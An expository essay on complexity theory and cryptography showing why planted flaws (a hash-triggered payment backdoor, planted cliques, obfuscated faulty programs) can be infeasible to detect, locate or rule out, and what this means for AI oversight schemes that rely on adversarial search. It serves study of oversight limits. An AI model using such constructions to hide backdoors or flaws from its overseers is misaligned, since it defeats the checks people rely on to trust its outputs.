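# Why a planted flaw can be far harder to find than to plant: evidence from cryptography and complexity theory, and what it means for AI oversight

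## Planting, detecting, locating and ruling out a flaw

A planted flaw is a defect that someone has deliberately built into an object such as a graph, a computer program, a machine-learning model or a long argument. Cryptographers have known for decades that a flaw can be planted in a moment but take longer to find than any computer will ever run. They use this gap to protect secret keys, which are quick to make and should be infeasible to recover. In AI safety, the gap is a concern. Several proposals for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors have an adversary, often a second AI system, search an output for faults, and treat the output as sound if the search finds none. The harder the faults are to find, the weaker the evidence a failed search provides that the output is sound.

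"Finding a flaw" can refer to tasks of very different difficulty. *Detecting* a flaw means deciding whether one is present, without having to show where. *Locating* it means pointing to the flaw itself, such as an input on which a program fails, a false step in an argument, or a planted set of nodes in a graph. *Certifying absence* means proving that there is no flaw. Complexity theorists call this refutation, a word that ordinarily means showing that an argument fails. *Removing* a flaw means producing an object that works properly, whether or not anyone learned what was wrong with it.

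### How the four tasks come apart

In a random network of a million nodes, a fair coin decides whether each pair is linked. To plant a group, someone secretly picks 20,000 nodes and raises the probability of a link between any two of them from 0.5 to 0.51. An untouched network has about 250 billion links, with a standard deviation of about 350,000. The planted group adds about two million links, more than five standard deviations, so anyone who counts the links can tell that the network was altered. However, the count doesn't show which nodes are in the group. Checking the nodes one by one doesn't help much either, because a member of the group has about 200 extra links, while the standard deviation of a node's link count is about 500.

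This is a case of the planted dense subgraph problem. *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* (Bresler and Jiang, 2023) uses this single model to compare the tasks. Write n for the number of nodes, k for the size of the group, and p and q for the link probabilities inside and outside it. Counting links detects the group when k⁴(p − q)² / (n²q(1 − q)) is large; in the example it is 64. The best known efficient methods for locating the group exactly need k²(p − q)² / (nq(1 − q)) to be large, and here it is 0.16. Theorists conjecture that no efficient method can do substantially better. The conjecture concerns what happens as n grows, so strictly it doesn't apply to any one network. Bresler and Jiang derive only part of the gap between detecting and locating, from a hardness assumption about planted cliques (groups in which every pair is linked).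 For planted cliques, detecting and locating are equally hard.

Certifying absence is harder than detecting for a different reason. A certificate has to be right about every network that receives one, whereas a detector only has to do well on the networks that the two recipes typically produce. Under Bresler and Jiang's definition, a certifying algorithm must never pass a network that contains an unusually dense group, and must still pass most of the untouched ones. Counting links fails the first requirement, because somebody could plant a dense group and then delete links elsewhere until the total looked normal.

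A user can also get around a flaw without detecting it. Suppose a program should multiply by 7 and keep the remainder after division by 101, but it gives wrong answers for about one input in a hundred, and nobody knows which inputs. To get the answer for 20 without entering 20, the user can pick a random number, say 50, run the program on 70 (20 + 50) and on 50, and subtract the results: 86 − 47 = 39, which is correct. Each attempt succeeds at least about 98% of the time, and a majority vote over many random picks makes errors as rare as the user likes. The method depends on the simple structure of multiplication, and most programs have no comparable structure.

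### A trigger behind a hash

The US standards institute NIST, in its *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, defines a hash algorithm as one that maps a message of arbitrary length to a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces a 256-bit digest.

Suppose a programmer maintains software that approves payments and wants it to approve a forged one. The programmer picks a random 512-bit string, computes its SHA-256 digest, and adds the digest to the code with an instruction to approve any payment whose reference field hashes to it. This hidden behaviour is a backdoor, which took one hash computation to plant, and the string that sets it off is the trigger.

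A colleague who wants to recover a trigger from the stored value knows no better method than trying inputs. NIST rates the "preimage resistance" of SHA-256 at 256 bits, which means on the order of 2²⁵⁶ tries, or about 10⁷⁷. A machine computing 10²¹ hashes a second would need around 10⁴⁸ years. Finding any two inputs that share a digest takes only about 2¹²⁸ tries, but that does not help find an input that matches the stored value. The programmer does have to choose a trigger that is hard to guess, because ordinary hardware can hash all of the roughly 200 billion strings of eight lowercase letters in well under an hour.

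Testing won't help the colleague, because a random payment triggers the backdoor with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Testing requires only black-box access, where the inspector sees just inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the inspector can also read the code, and one careful reading is enough to detect the backdoor. Programs often compare hashes with stored values for legitimate reasons, especially to check passwords, but those reasons don't explain a comparison that skips the fraud rules. The colleague can then delete the backdoor, but still can't locate a payment that triggers it.

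Ruling out a flaw can be infeasible even when the program is harmless. Suppose the reference field is shortened to exactly 256 bits and the stored value can be arbitrary. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, about 37% of all possible digests are not the hash of any 256-bit input. If the stored value is one of those, the suspicious branch can never run and the program is sound, but the only known way to prove this is to hash all 2²⁵⁶ inputs.

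### Efficient computation, P, NP and coNP

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The definition is crude, since even n¹⁰⁰ counts as efficient, and it describes growth rather than running time at any fixed size, so cryptographers also give concrete step counts, such as 2²⁵⁶, for the systems people use.

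P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient algorithm can answer. NP is the class in which every "yes" has short evidence that can be checked efficiently. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such evidence. "Does some input make this program approve a forged payment?" is a question in NP, because the input itself is the evidence. Locating a flaw means finding such an input, while ruling one out means proving that none exists. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, and if they do, some flawless programs will have no short proof that they are flawless, whatever system of proof people adopt.

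Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. After a run of AI proofs in complexity theory, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt a proof was "not far". If P and NP were equal, there would be efficient algorithms for detecting, locating and ruling out any flaw that is easy to check once pointed out.

An inspector with a perfect detector could also locate the flaw. The inspector would ask whether a trigger exists that begins with 0 and, if not, conclude that it begins with 1. Repeating this for each bit would reveal the entire trigger after 512 questions. So for programs in general, either detecting and locating are both feasible or neither is. In the payment program, detecting is easy and locating is not, because the colleague who reads the code has only a counting argument, not a perfect detector. There are vastly more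 512-bit strings than digests, so some string almost certainly matches the stored value, and that stays true whichever value the first bit takes. Once the colleague has fixed about 256 bits, counting no longer settles whether a matching string remains, and the only known way to find out is to try the remaining strings.

### One-way functions

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. This is not enough for a planter, who needs a way to generate instances that are almost always hard, along with their answers. That requires average-case hardness, whose standard form is the *one-way function*, a function f that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. To plant an answer, the planter picks x at random and publishes f(x). Any efficient algorithm given f(x) then has only a negligible chance of returning some x′ with f(x′) = f(x),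 where negligible means that the chance shrinks faster than one over any power of the input length.

Multiplying two large primes is the textbook candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the factors. But *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) points out that basically no problems have been proved hard in the required sense. A proof that one-way functions exist would show that P and NP differ, but nobody knows whether the converse holds. Even the proof that Aaronson expects, that P and NP differ, might therefore leave every cryptographic system dependent on a *hardness assumption*, an unproved but much-studied claim that no efficient algorithm solves some problem.

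The evidence for such assumptions is largely that capable people have attacked them and failed. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that confidence in a system should rest on its record under rigorous scrutiny. Cook's *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that factoring and elliptic curves have a lot of mathematical structure for a new discovery to exploit, while SHA-256 is mostly "muddle", and few people expect a mathematical breakthrough to threaten it. Muddle offers some protection but does not guarantee security. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) includes a new attack, found with an AI model, on a cut-down version of AES, a cipher that Cook groups with SHA-256.

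### Two kinds of indistinguishability

Results about undetectable flaws usually involve two recipes, one that makes clean objects and one that makes flawed ones. They concern whether an inspector who receives a single object can tell which recipe made it. The inspector may be unable to tell in two quite different senses.

Two distributions are *statistically indistinguishable* if they are so close that no algorithm, however slow, can reliably tell them apart. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. If a sample is equally likely to come from either of two distributions at distance d, the best possible test identifies its source with probability (1 + d)/2. For example, if a coin's chance of heads exceeds one half by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the distribution of results from a thousand flips is within 2⁻⁹⁰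 of a fair coin's. Unlimited computing power would not help an inspector detect the bias, because the results contain almost no information about it.

Two distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart with noticeable success, even though they may be very different. For example, a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 random bits into 256 can output at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. An inspector with unlimited time could list all the outputs and almost never mistake a random string for one of them. If the generator is sound, an efficient inspector does not do noticeably better than guessing. Theorists have proved that one-way functions are enough to build sound generators. This kind of protection against detection holds only as long as the underlying hardness assumption does.

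When clean and flawed objects are computationally indistinguishable, locating a flaw is normally infeasible too. A method that could locate checkable flaws could also detect them, since it would find one in a flawed object and none in a clean one. The million-node network shows that the converse fails, because being able to detect a flaw does not guarantee being able to locate it.

### Flaws that someone can place and flaws that nobody can

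The programmer in the payment example knows the trigger and keeps it secret. The programmer could instead generate 256 random bits and store them directly, without hashing anything. With a 512-bit reference field, an enormous number of triggers would still exist, but nobody, including the programmer, would know one. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the two programs are statistically indistinguishable, so no inspection of the code could reveal how the stored value was made, and so whether anyone knows a trigger.

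Whether the planter can locate the flaw matters in practice. A planter who knows where it is can use it at will, but might also leak or sell the secret, or confess, and an overseer can try to reward confession. If nobody can locate the flaw, the planter can neither use it at will nor reveal where it is, so rewarding confession doesn't work. Both an honest expert and the dishonest expert who wrote a long argument may be sure that it contains a false step but be unable to point to it. Arguments built on the factors of a large number can have this property, and they cause trouble for schemes in which one AI system wins by exposing another's mistakes.

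Flaws of this sort can exist without anyone planting them. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that tests of unreleased models at both companies had exposed weaknesses in part of the cryptography the internet relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than in anyone's code, so they existed before anyone could have pointed to them, and locating them did not remove them. The remedy is to move to different cryptography, which both companies plan to finish doing for their own systems in the first half of 2027.

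### When finding is as easy as planting

Many flaws have no such protection. Suppose a saboteur makes a program give wrong answers on 1% of its inputs, and a tester can recognise a wrong answer. Then 459 random tests expose the fault with 99% probability, and a thousand tests miss it about once in 23,000 attempts. In general, a small multiple of 1/ε random tests will very likely expose a fault that affects a share ε of inputs. Finding such a fault takes hardly more work than planting it. In some objects, even a single flaw is easy to find. One pass through an alphabetical list detects and locates any name out of order, or certifies that there is none, and re-sorting removes the fault.

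Rarity alone hides a flaw from testers but not from people who read the code. If the programmer had stored the 512-bit trigger in plain form, with an instruction to approve any payment that carries it, random testing would be just as unlikely to find it, but any colleague who opened the file could copy the trigger.

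## Solutions planted in random problems

Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to be hard to invert, but problems that nobody designed can also hide a planted solution. Theorists have most studied the planted clique problem, where the solution is a group of nodes in which every pair is linked. The planter starts with n nodes and links each pair independently with probability 1/2, then chooses k nodes uniformly at random and adds every missing link between them. The planter knows which k nodes were chosen, but everyone else sees only the finished graph.

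A random graph with a million nodes contains, on average, about 130 cliques of 33 nodes, but the expected number with 40 nodes is around 10⁻⁴³. A clique of 100 therefore can't plausibly be an accident, and anyone who has the list of members can confirm it by checking 4,950 pairs. Without the list, a planted clique of that size is hard to notice. Planting it adds about 2,475 links to some 250 billion, which is less than a hundredth of the standard deviation of the total. Each member gains about 50 links, while the standard deviation of a node's link count is 500.

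### What a search costs

Exhaustive search can find the planted group in principle. Cliques that arise by chance have fewer than 40 nodes, so an inspector can check every set of 40, and any set that forms a clique reveals the planted group. A million nodes have about 10¹⁹² such sets. In general the search takes n^O(log n) steps, which theorists call quasi-polynomial time. The exponent grows with the logarithm of n, whereas in polynomial time it is fixed.

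Large cliques are much easier to find. In a clique of 10,000, each member has about 5,000 extra links, or ten standard deviations, so listing the best-connected nodes is enough to find the clique. For smaller cliques, the standard tool is a spectral method. Write the graph as an n-by-n matrix A, with +1 for a link, −1 for a missing link and 0 on the diagonal. Its largest eigenvalue is the maximum of uᵀAu / uᵀu over all nonzero lists of weights u on the nodes. In a graph with no planted clique, this is about 2√n, here 2,000. Planting a clique with more than √n members raises this eigenvalue noticeably, and the weights that achieve the maximum are concentrated on the members.

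Later methods lowered the constant in front of √n, as Kunisky and Mao (2026) describe in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*. Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov proved in 1998 that a spectral method finds cliques of 10√n nodes in about n³ steps. Deshpande and Montanari later reached 0.61√n using message passing, in which nodes repeatedly update estimates of whether their neighbours belong to the clique. Their method takes little more than n² steps, which is close to the time needed to read the graph. Kunisky and Mao reach 0.332√n in about n^2.37 steps. They score a small pattern of pairs by multiplying its +1s and −1s, then add up the scores over every place the pattern could go in the graph. The scores average zero in an untouched graph, while every score inside a clique is +1. Counting tree-shaped patterns this way matches message passing.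 The new algorithm counts richer patterns that contain cycles, and uses random colourings of the nodes and fast matrix multiplication to estimate the total without listing every placement.

An inspector can get below any of these constants by guessing a few members of the clique and keeping only the nodes linked to all of them. Each correct guess discards about half of the other nodes and none of the clique. Six correct guesses would cut the million-node graph to about 15,600 nodes with 94 clique members left. That is 0.75 times the square root of the new node count, which is large enough for message passing to find them. Six nodes chosen at random all fall inside the clique about once in 10²⁴ tries. The inspector can reject most wrong choices immediately because the six nodes are not all linked to each other, and the whole search takes very roughly 10²⁸ steps. The machine that would need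 10⁴⁸ years to find the payment trigger could finish this search in months.

So finding a clique of 100 in a million nodes takes a lot of computation, but the clique is protected by scale and isn't hidden in the way a hash preimage is. If both numbers are squared, to a trillion nodes and a clique of 10,000, the same method needs twelve correct guesses and about 10⁹⁶ tries. With a polynomial-time method, the number of tries would only have squared, from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁸. In both graphs k is the cube root of n, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for cliques that grow at that rate. If the clique had stayed at a tenth of √n, six guesses would have been enough at any size, and the search would have taken polynomial time.

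### The conjecture and the evidence for it

The planted clique conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can detect a planted clique much smaller than √n in a random graph with n vertices. *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements* (Havlicek, Docter and Khot, 2026) gives a recent statement of it. Suppose the planted clique has size n^(1/2−ε), rounded down, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1/2. Then, for every randomised polynomial-time algorithm, the probability of reporting a clique differs between planted and untouched graphs by an amount that goes to zero as n grows. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, so for now the support consists of failed attacks and theorems about restricted kinds of algorithm.

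Jerrum (1992) proved the oldest and weakest of these theorems, which concerns a random search called the Metropolis process. *On the Cryptanalysis via Approximation of Cryptographic Primitives* (2017) describes its steps. The process keeps a current clique and repeatedly picks a node at random. If the node is linked to every member of the clique, it joins. If it is already a member, it leaves with probability 1/λ, for some fixed λ above 1. In the long run, each clique of size s appears with probability proportional to λˢ, so the process favours larger cliques. Jerrum proved that when k is well below √n, the process can still take longer than any polynomial in n to reach a clique even slightly larger than log₂ n, which is about 20 in the million-node graph.

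*Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process* (2022) points out that Jerrum proved only that the process has some bad starting point, and never showed that it succeeds on cliques larger than √n. The process also misses planted cliques of nearly linear size, which an inspector could find by counting each node's links. Because it fails on easy cases as well as hard ones, its failures don't show where the hard cases begin. According to Kunisky and Mao, variants of the process do find cliques whose size is some constant times √n, so the failure was partly due to the particular search used.

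Statistical-query algorithms are a much broader class. They have unlimited computing time but no access to individual data points. They receive only averages over the data, each with a small error that an adversary may choose. Much of everyday statistics and machine learning fits this description. However, the model requires many independent samples, and a planted clique instance is a single graph. The lower bound therefore concerns a two-sided version of the problem, where each sample is one node's row of links. The survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) reports that this bound gives the expected threshold of √n. The bound does not rule out algorithms that work with the individual entries.

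Sum-of-squares algorithms do use the individual entries. They express "this graph has a k-clique" as a set of polynomial equations and look for a contradiction, using the fact that a sum of squares can't be negative. The polynomials have degree at most d, and the running time is n^O(d). Barak and colleagues proved in 2019 that for any fixed d these algorithms fail to rule out a k-clique in a random graph when k is well below √n. Kunisky and Mao note that the bound applies for k up to n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)), where c is a constant, so it doesn't cover sizes just under √n. Wein points out that the theorem is about proving that no clique exists, and an algorithm can fail at that and still detect planted cliques. However, the proof of the theorem also contains evidence, based on low-degree polynomials, that detection is hard.

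Riazanov (2026) proved exponential lower bounds on the length of proofs that random dense graphs have no large clique, in two other proof systems: cutting planes and a restricted form of resolution over parities. No search method can get around these bounds, because neither system has a short proof. Other proof systems might still have one.

These frameworks all misclassify certain systems of exact linear equations as hard, even though Gaussian elimination solves them. The lower bounds also don't automatically apply to quantum computers. Havlicek and colleagues call it an open question whether similar barriers exist for quantum algorithms, and the quantum version of the conjecture is a separate assumption.

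### One conjecture in many forms

Versions of the conjecture differ in what the algorithm must do and how often it must succeed. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, proved that most of these versions are either all true or all false. If an efficient algorithm could find the clique in just one graph out of every n¹⁰⁰, another could find it in all but an exponentially small share of graphs. If an efficient algorithm could reliably detect cliques somewhat smaller than √n, another could locate them. Finding a part of the planted clique slightly larger than the cliques that occur by chance is as hard as finding all of it.

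The theorem doesn't prove any version of the conjecture, but it means that a failed attack on one counts as evidence for the others. It also rules out a middle ground in which cliques are easy to find in a noticeable minority of graphs but hard to find in the rest. Finally, it connects the random problem to a worst-case one by showing that the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that cliques are hard to find in at least some of the graphs that no computer program can describe much more briefly than by listing their links. Hirahara and Shimizu regard this as new evidence for the conjecture, since finding large cliques in arbitrary graphs is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method would make P equal NP.

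The details of such conjectures are easy to get wrong. In 2022, Elrazik and colleagues assumed that no efficient test beats guessing by more than about 1/n. Simply counting links beats guessing by an amount proportional to k²/n. This was little-known folklore, and Hirahara and Shimizu credit a blog post by Luca Trevisan for it. The false assumption invalidated the 2022 results, but a weaker version of the assumption repairs them.

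For the 100-node clique, the counting test is right about 50.14% of the time when planted and untouched graphs are equally likely. Nagda and Raghavendra (2025), in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, proved that if the conjecture holds, no efficient test can increase this small advantage over guessing by more than a vanishing fraction. They also showed that a planter can push the advantage of every efficient test below 1/n¹⁰⁰, or any other fixed power, by departing from the standard recipe. The planter slightly changes which planted graphs are likely to appear and adds a little noise, leaving a large clique in place. Inspectors who calibrate their tests on the standard recipe will overestimate their chances against a planter who alters it to avoid detection.

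### When certifying is harder than detecting

An efficient method for locating a planted structure also gives an efficient way to detect it. Wein explains that, under natural conditions, an efficient method for certifying the structure's absence does too, by treating any graph that fails to get a certificate as planted. Neither locating nor certifying generally gives a method for the other, since locating concerns planted graphs and certifying concerns untouched ones.

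For cliques, theorists believe that all three become feasible at around √n, but the constants can differ. Any graph with a k-clique has a largest eigenvalue of at least k − 1, so the spectral method can also certify that a graph has no k-clique if its largest eigenvalue is below that. In the million-node graph, planting a clique of 1,500 would raise the largest eigenvalue from about 2,000 to about 2,170, which the method detects easily. But it cannot certify that an untouched graph has no such clique, because the eigenvalue would have to be below 1,499 and it is about 2,000.

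The gap is wider for groups that are only unusually dense. Counting all the links detects the earlier group of 20,000 in a million nodes when 51% of its pairs have links. The spectral method starts to pick out members at about 52.5%. In an untouched graph, practically no group of that size exceeds 51.6%, but the largest eigenvalue only lets us certify that none exceeds 55%. Bresler and Jiang proved that no efficient method can beat this kind of certificate by more than logarithmic factors as n grows. Their proof assumes that cliques stay hidden even from an inspector who knows a division of the nodes into k equal blocks, each containing exactly one clique member. At a million nodes, logarithmic factors could cover the whole range from 51.6% to 55%, so the theorem doesn't settle whether an efficient method could do better in this case.

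Logic puzzles show the difference most clearly. A random 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each of which picks three yes-or-no variables at random and requires at least one of them to take a stated value. With a million variables and 100 million conditions, the chance that some assignment satisfies every condition is below 2^(−18,000,000). A solution can be planted by choosing a secret assignment and keeping only the conditions it satisfies. A condition's three values can be stated in eight ways. The secret assignment satisfies seven of these, and in four of the seven, a given variable's stated value matches its secret value. Each variable occurs in about 300 conditions, so choosing the value stated most often for each variable recovers more than 99% of the secret assignment.

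Yet nobody knows how to efficiently certify that an untouched formula has no solution unless it has at least roughly n^1.5 conditions, which is a billion in this case, ignoring constant factors. A certifier has to rule out every planter, including one who avoids the bias. Such a planter can mostly keep conditions in which an odd number of the three variables match the secret assignment. Each variable then matches half the time, so the majority vote doesn't help. Linear algebra could detect an exact parity rule, so the planter also keeps a few conditions with two matches, adjusting the proportions so that each variable still matches half the time. According to Wein, theorists believe that a planted solution is hard to detect in the corresponding problem of noisy parity equations when there are far fewer than n^1.5 equations.

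Solutions can also be hard to find when nobody planted them. A random million-node graph almost certainly contains a clique of 33 nodes. A simple greedy search, which adds any node connected to all those already chosen, typically stops at around 20. Karp asked in 1976 whether an efficient algorithm could do substantially better as the graph grows, and Wein reports that nobody has found one.

### Bad assets in a bundle

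Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge applied the idea to finance in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2011). A bank bundles assets such as mortgages into derivatives and knows, unlike its buyers, which assets are likely to fail. Economists had argued that bundling makes the buyers' ignorance matter less, because a few bad assets spread evenly over many derivatives hardly affect any one of them.

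Suppose that each product contains 100 assets and pays nothing if more than 20 default. Ordinary assets default independently with probability 10%, and bad ones always default. A product with one bad asset then pays nothing about 0.2% of the time, while a product with ten pays nothing nearly 30% of the time. A dishonest seller can therefore make a few chosen products much more likely to fail by concentrating bad assets in them, while assigning the other assets at random.

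Buyers may see exactly which assets back each product. This information forms a graph linking assets to products, and the tampering is a planted dense subgraph, in which some products share unusually many assets. With suitable parameters, a buyer with unlimited computing power would notice the tampering, but a buyer limited to efficient computation would not if planted dense subgraphs of this type are as hard to detect as theorists believe. Buyers who know they can't check would have to lower their offers for every product, including those of honest sellers, so derivatives could increase the cost of hidden information.

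The argument shows that a seller could concentrate bad assets undetected, but it is not evidence that any bank did so. The hardness applies to large random assignments, so it doesn't establish that tampering in a particular set of products would be hard to find. The argument also assumes that the seller chooses where each asset goes. If a public lottery assigned the assets, the seller could not concentrate the bad ones, and nobody would need to check for it.

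### Encryption from a hidden clique

Cryptographers have wanted to use planted cliques for decades. The planter holds a secret that others can't recover, which is enough for a one-way function. Public-key encryption requires more, because strangers must be able to encrypt messages that only the holder of the secret can read. Nearly all known public-key schemes rely on highly structured problems in number theory, coding theory or lattices. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme that combines the planted clique conjecture with a second assumption, about noisy linear equations.

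For the second ingredient, someone publishes many linear equations in secret unknowns, with arithmetic done modulo a prime. Each equation involves only a few of the unknowns, and a small share of the right-hand sides are wrong. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell these right-hand sides from random numbers, provided that the system is *expanding*, which means that every small group of equations involves many different unknowns.

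A small group of equations with too few unknowns would break this. One example is x + y = 7, x − y = 1 and 2x + y = 11. For any x and y, three times the first left-hand side plus the second equals twice the third. The same relation holds for the right-hand sides, since 21 + 1 = 22. Random right-hand sides would almost never satisfy it when the prime is large. Anyone who knows such a group can therefore tell equations with a planted solution from equations with random right-hand sides, as long as errors rarely fall in the group.

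In outline, the key's owner plants a clique in a random graph and converts the graph into a pattern of equations, so that the clique becomes a small group of equations with too few unknowns. The pattern is the public key. To send a bit, a stranger fills in the right-hand sides with either noisy values computed from a fresh secret or random numbers, and the owner uses the hidden group to tell which was used. An eavesdropper can't tell the graph from one with no planted clique. In a graph with no planted clique, the pattern is expanding, so the second assumption protects the message.

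Ghosal and colleagues proved that the scheme is secure if both assumptions hold. Researchers did not know how to build public-key encryption from either one alone at these settings, and building it from planted clique alone remains open. The clique assumption is also somewhat stronger than the usual one, because it must hold against algorithms that run for n^(log^α n) steps, for some α between 0 and 1. This is more than polynomial time but less than exhaustive search takes. Exhaustive search takes only n^O(log n) steps, so a key based on a clique would have to be far larger than one whose best known attack takes exponential time.

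An earlier attempt, Hudoba's 2016 encryption scheme, hid a clique in a modified random graph. In 2024, other researchers published a polynomial-time attack that recovers the scheme's secret key. The conjecture covers only cliques planted by the standard method, so a designer who changes the method has to justify its security separately.

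## Faults hidden in obfuscated programs

A planted clique is hard to find because its links look like the random links around it. Program code is usually easier to inspect, because people write it to be read. A colleague who opens the payment software sees the hash comparison at once. To hide a fault from readers as well as testers, a planter has to obfuscate the program, which in cryptography means rewriting it so that reading the code reveals no more than running it.

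### Comparing two programs

Reading code has limits even when nobody is hiding anything. The simplest kind of program is a Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns n input bits into an output. An inspector with a trusted circuit and a suspect one may want to know whether they ever give different outputs. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that an efficient method for solving it would give efficient methods for every other problem in NP. For example, a circuit can check whether its input is a correct solution to a given Sudoku, outputting 1 if it is and 0 if not. If the puzzle has a solution, this circuit differs from one that always outputs 0. Otherwise, the two agree on every input. The same construction works for any problem whose solutions a circuit can check. The opposite question, whether two circuits always agree, is coNP-complete.

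Most programs also contain loops that might run forever, which makes checking them harder still. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm, however slow, can correctly answer a question about behaviour for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. For example, a tool that could tell whether any given program ever approves a forged payment could also be used to tell whether a program unrelated to payments ever finishes. Someone could add a last line that approves a forged payment, and the tool's answer would show whether the program reaches that line. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program finishes.

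An inspector can always test a circuit on every input, but each extra input bit doubles the work. If a circuit takes 64-bit inputs and one of the 2⁶⁴ is bad, a machine that runs a billion tests a second needs up to about 585 years to find it. A million such machines would need up to about five hours. With 128-bit inputs, the million machines would need up to about 10¹⁶ years.

NP-completeness and Rice's theorem are worst-case results, and engineers do prove particular programs correct. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) describe both results as a source of hope that obfuscation is possible, but call the inference "highly speculative".

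### Why the strongest form is impossible

An obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm that turns a program into another that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. Under the strongest definition, the new program must be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything an efficient algorithm can work out from the code (white-box access) it could also work out just by running the program on inputs of its choice (black-box access).

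Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator achieves this for all programs. Their proof uses the fact that one program can take another's code as input. It starts with two long random strings, α and β. Program C returns β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only run C and D will almost certainly never try α, so they will see only zeros. But someone who has code for C, however scrambled, can feed it to D and get a 1. D would return 0 for a program that always returns zeros, so having the code lets them distinguish C from such a program, which they almost certainly couldn't do with black-box access alone. Combining C and D into one program extends the argument to a single obfuscated program.

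For circuits, the argument needs an extra construction because the obfuscated version of C may be too long to fit into D's input. That construction uses one-way functions, but the theorem doesn't have to assume them, since they must exist if an efficient obfuscator of this kind does. The theorem rules out an obfuscation method that works for every program. The counterexamples are contrived, though, and many useful programs may still have virtual black-box obfuscations.

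### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and agree on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell an obfuscation of one from an obfuscation of the other. For example, one circuit might compute "x and (y or z)" and the other "(x and y) or (x and z)", with idle gates added to make the sizes equal. The obfuscated code must not show which formula the programmer started from.

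The definition requires only that the code reveal the same things about both circuits, whatever those things are. But as Garg, Gentry and colleagues note in *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, iO hides anything that any obfuscator can hide. Suppose some other obfuscator turns program P into a program Q that hides a secret. Applying iO to Q can't reveal the secret, because anyone who holds Q could apply iO themselves. P and Q behave identically, so once P is padded with idle gates to match Q's size, an iO obfuscation of P looks just like one of Q and hides the secret too.

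iO alone doesn't guarantee that anything is hard to find. Mahmoody, Mohammed and colleagues (2016) point out in *Lower Bounds on Assumptions behind Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that iO exists if P equals NP. An efficient algorithm could then replace each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. Equivalent circuits of the same size would become identical, which satisfies the definition of iO perfectly, but inspectors could also find any fault that is easy to check. Results about hidden faults therefore assume one-way functions as well as iO.

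Cryptographers proposed the first candidate for general iO in 2013. In *New Negative Results on Differing-Inputs Obfuscation*, Bellare, Stepanovs and Waters (2016) described the candidates of the time as resting on heavy, ad hoc assumptions, and attackers kept breaking them. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) then built iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. Two concern noisy linear equations, one concerns pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits, and one concerns groups built from elliptic curves. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve assumption. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the main open question in the area is whether iO that survives quantum computers exists.

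Nobody can yet use iO on a realistic program. For very small inputs it's trivial, because a table of all the outputs reveals nothing beyond the function itself, and a 12-bit input needs only 4,096 rows. Yet one implementation took almost four hours to obfuscate a function with a 12-bit input, and about an hour to evaluate it. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate that their design makes one slow step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. That step now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the time needed to run the obfuscated program, so even if the step took only a nanosecond, one run would take more than 10¹⁶ years. PSE's *Machina iO*, a roadmap from a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, scheduled a first obfuscation with 64 or more input bits for the third quarter of 2026. Part of the difficulty, as Jain and Jin explain, is that the security proof of every known general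 construction weakens exponentially as inputs get longer, so designers have to compensate with larger parameters.

For now, iO is not a practical tool for saboteurs. But if iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient method can catch hidden faults in every program.

### A bad input that the checker can't recognise

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves a strong version of this limit. An attacker prepares a clean program, then receives a randomly chosen input x\* and prepares a faulty program that gives the wrong answer on x\* and almost nowhere else. A checker receives either the clean program with a random input or the faulty program with x\*, with equal probability, and must say which. The checker has the full code and knows the attacker's method. By Theorem 5.5, if one-way functions and iO exist, an attacker can ensure that every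 efficient checker is right at best barely more than half the time.

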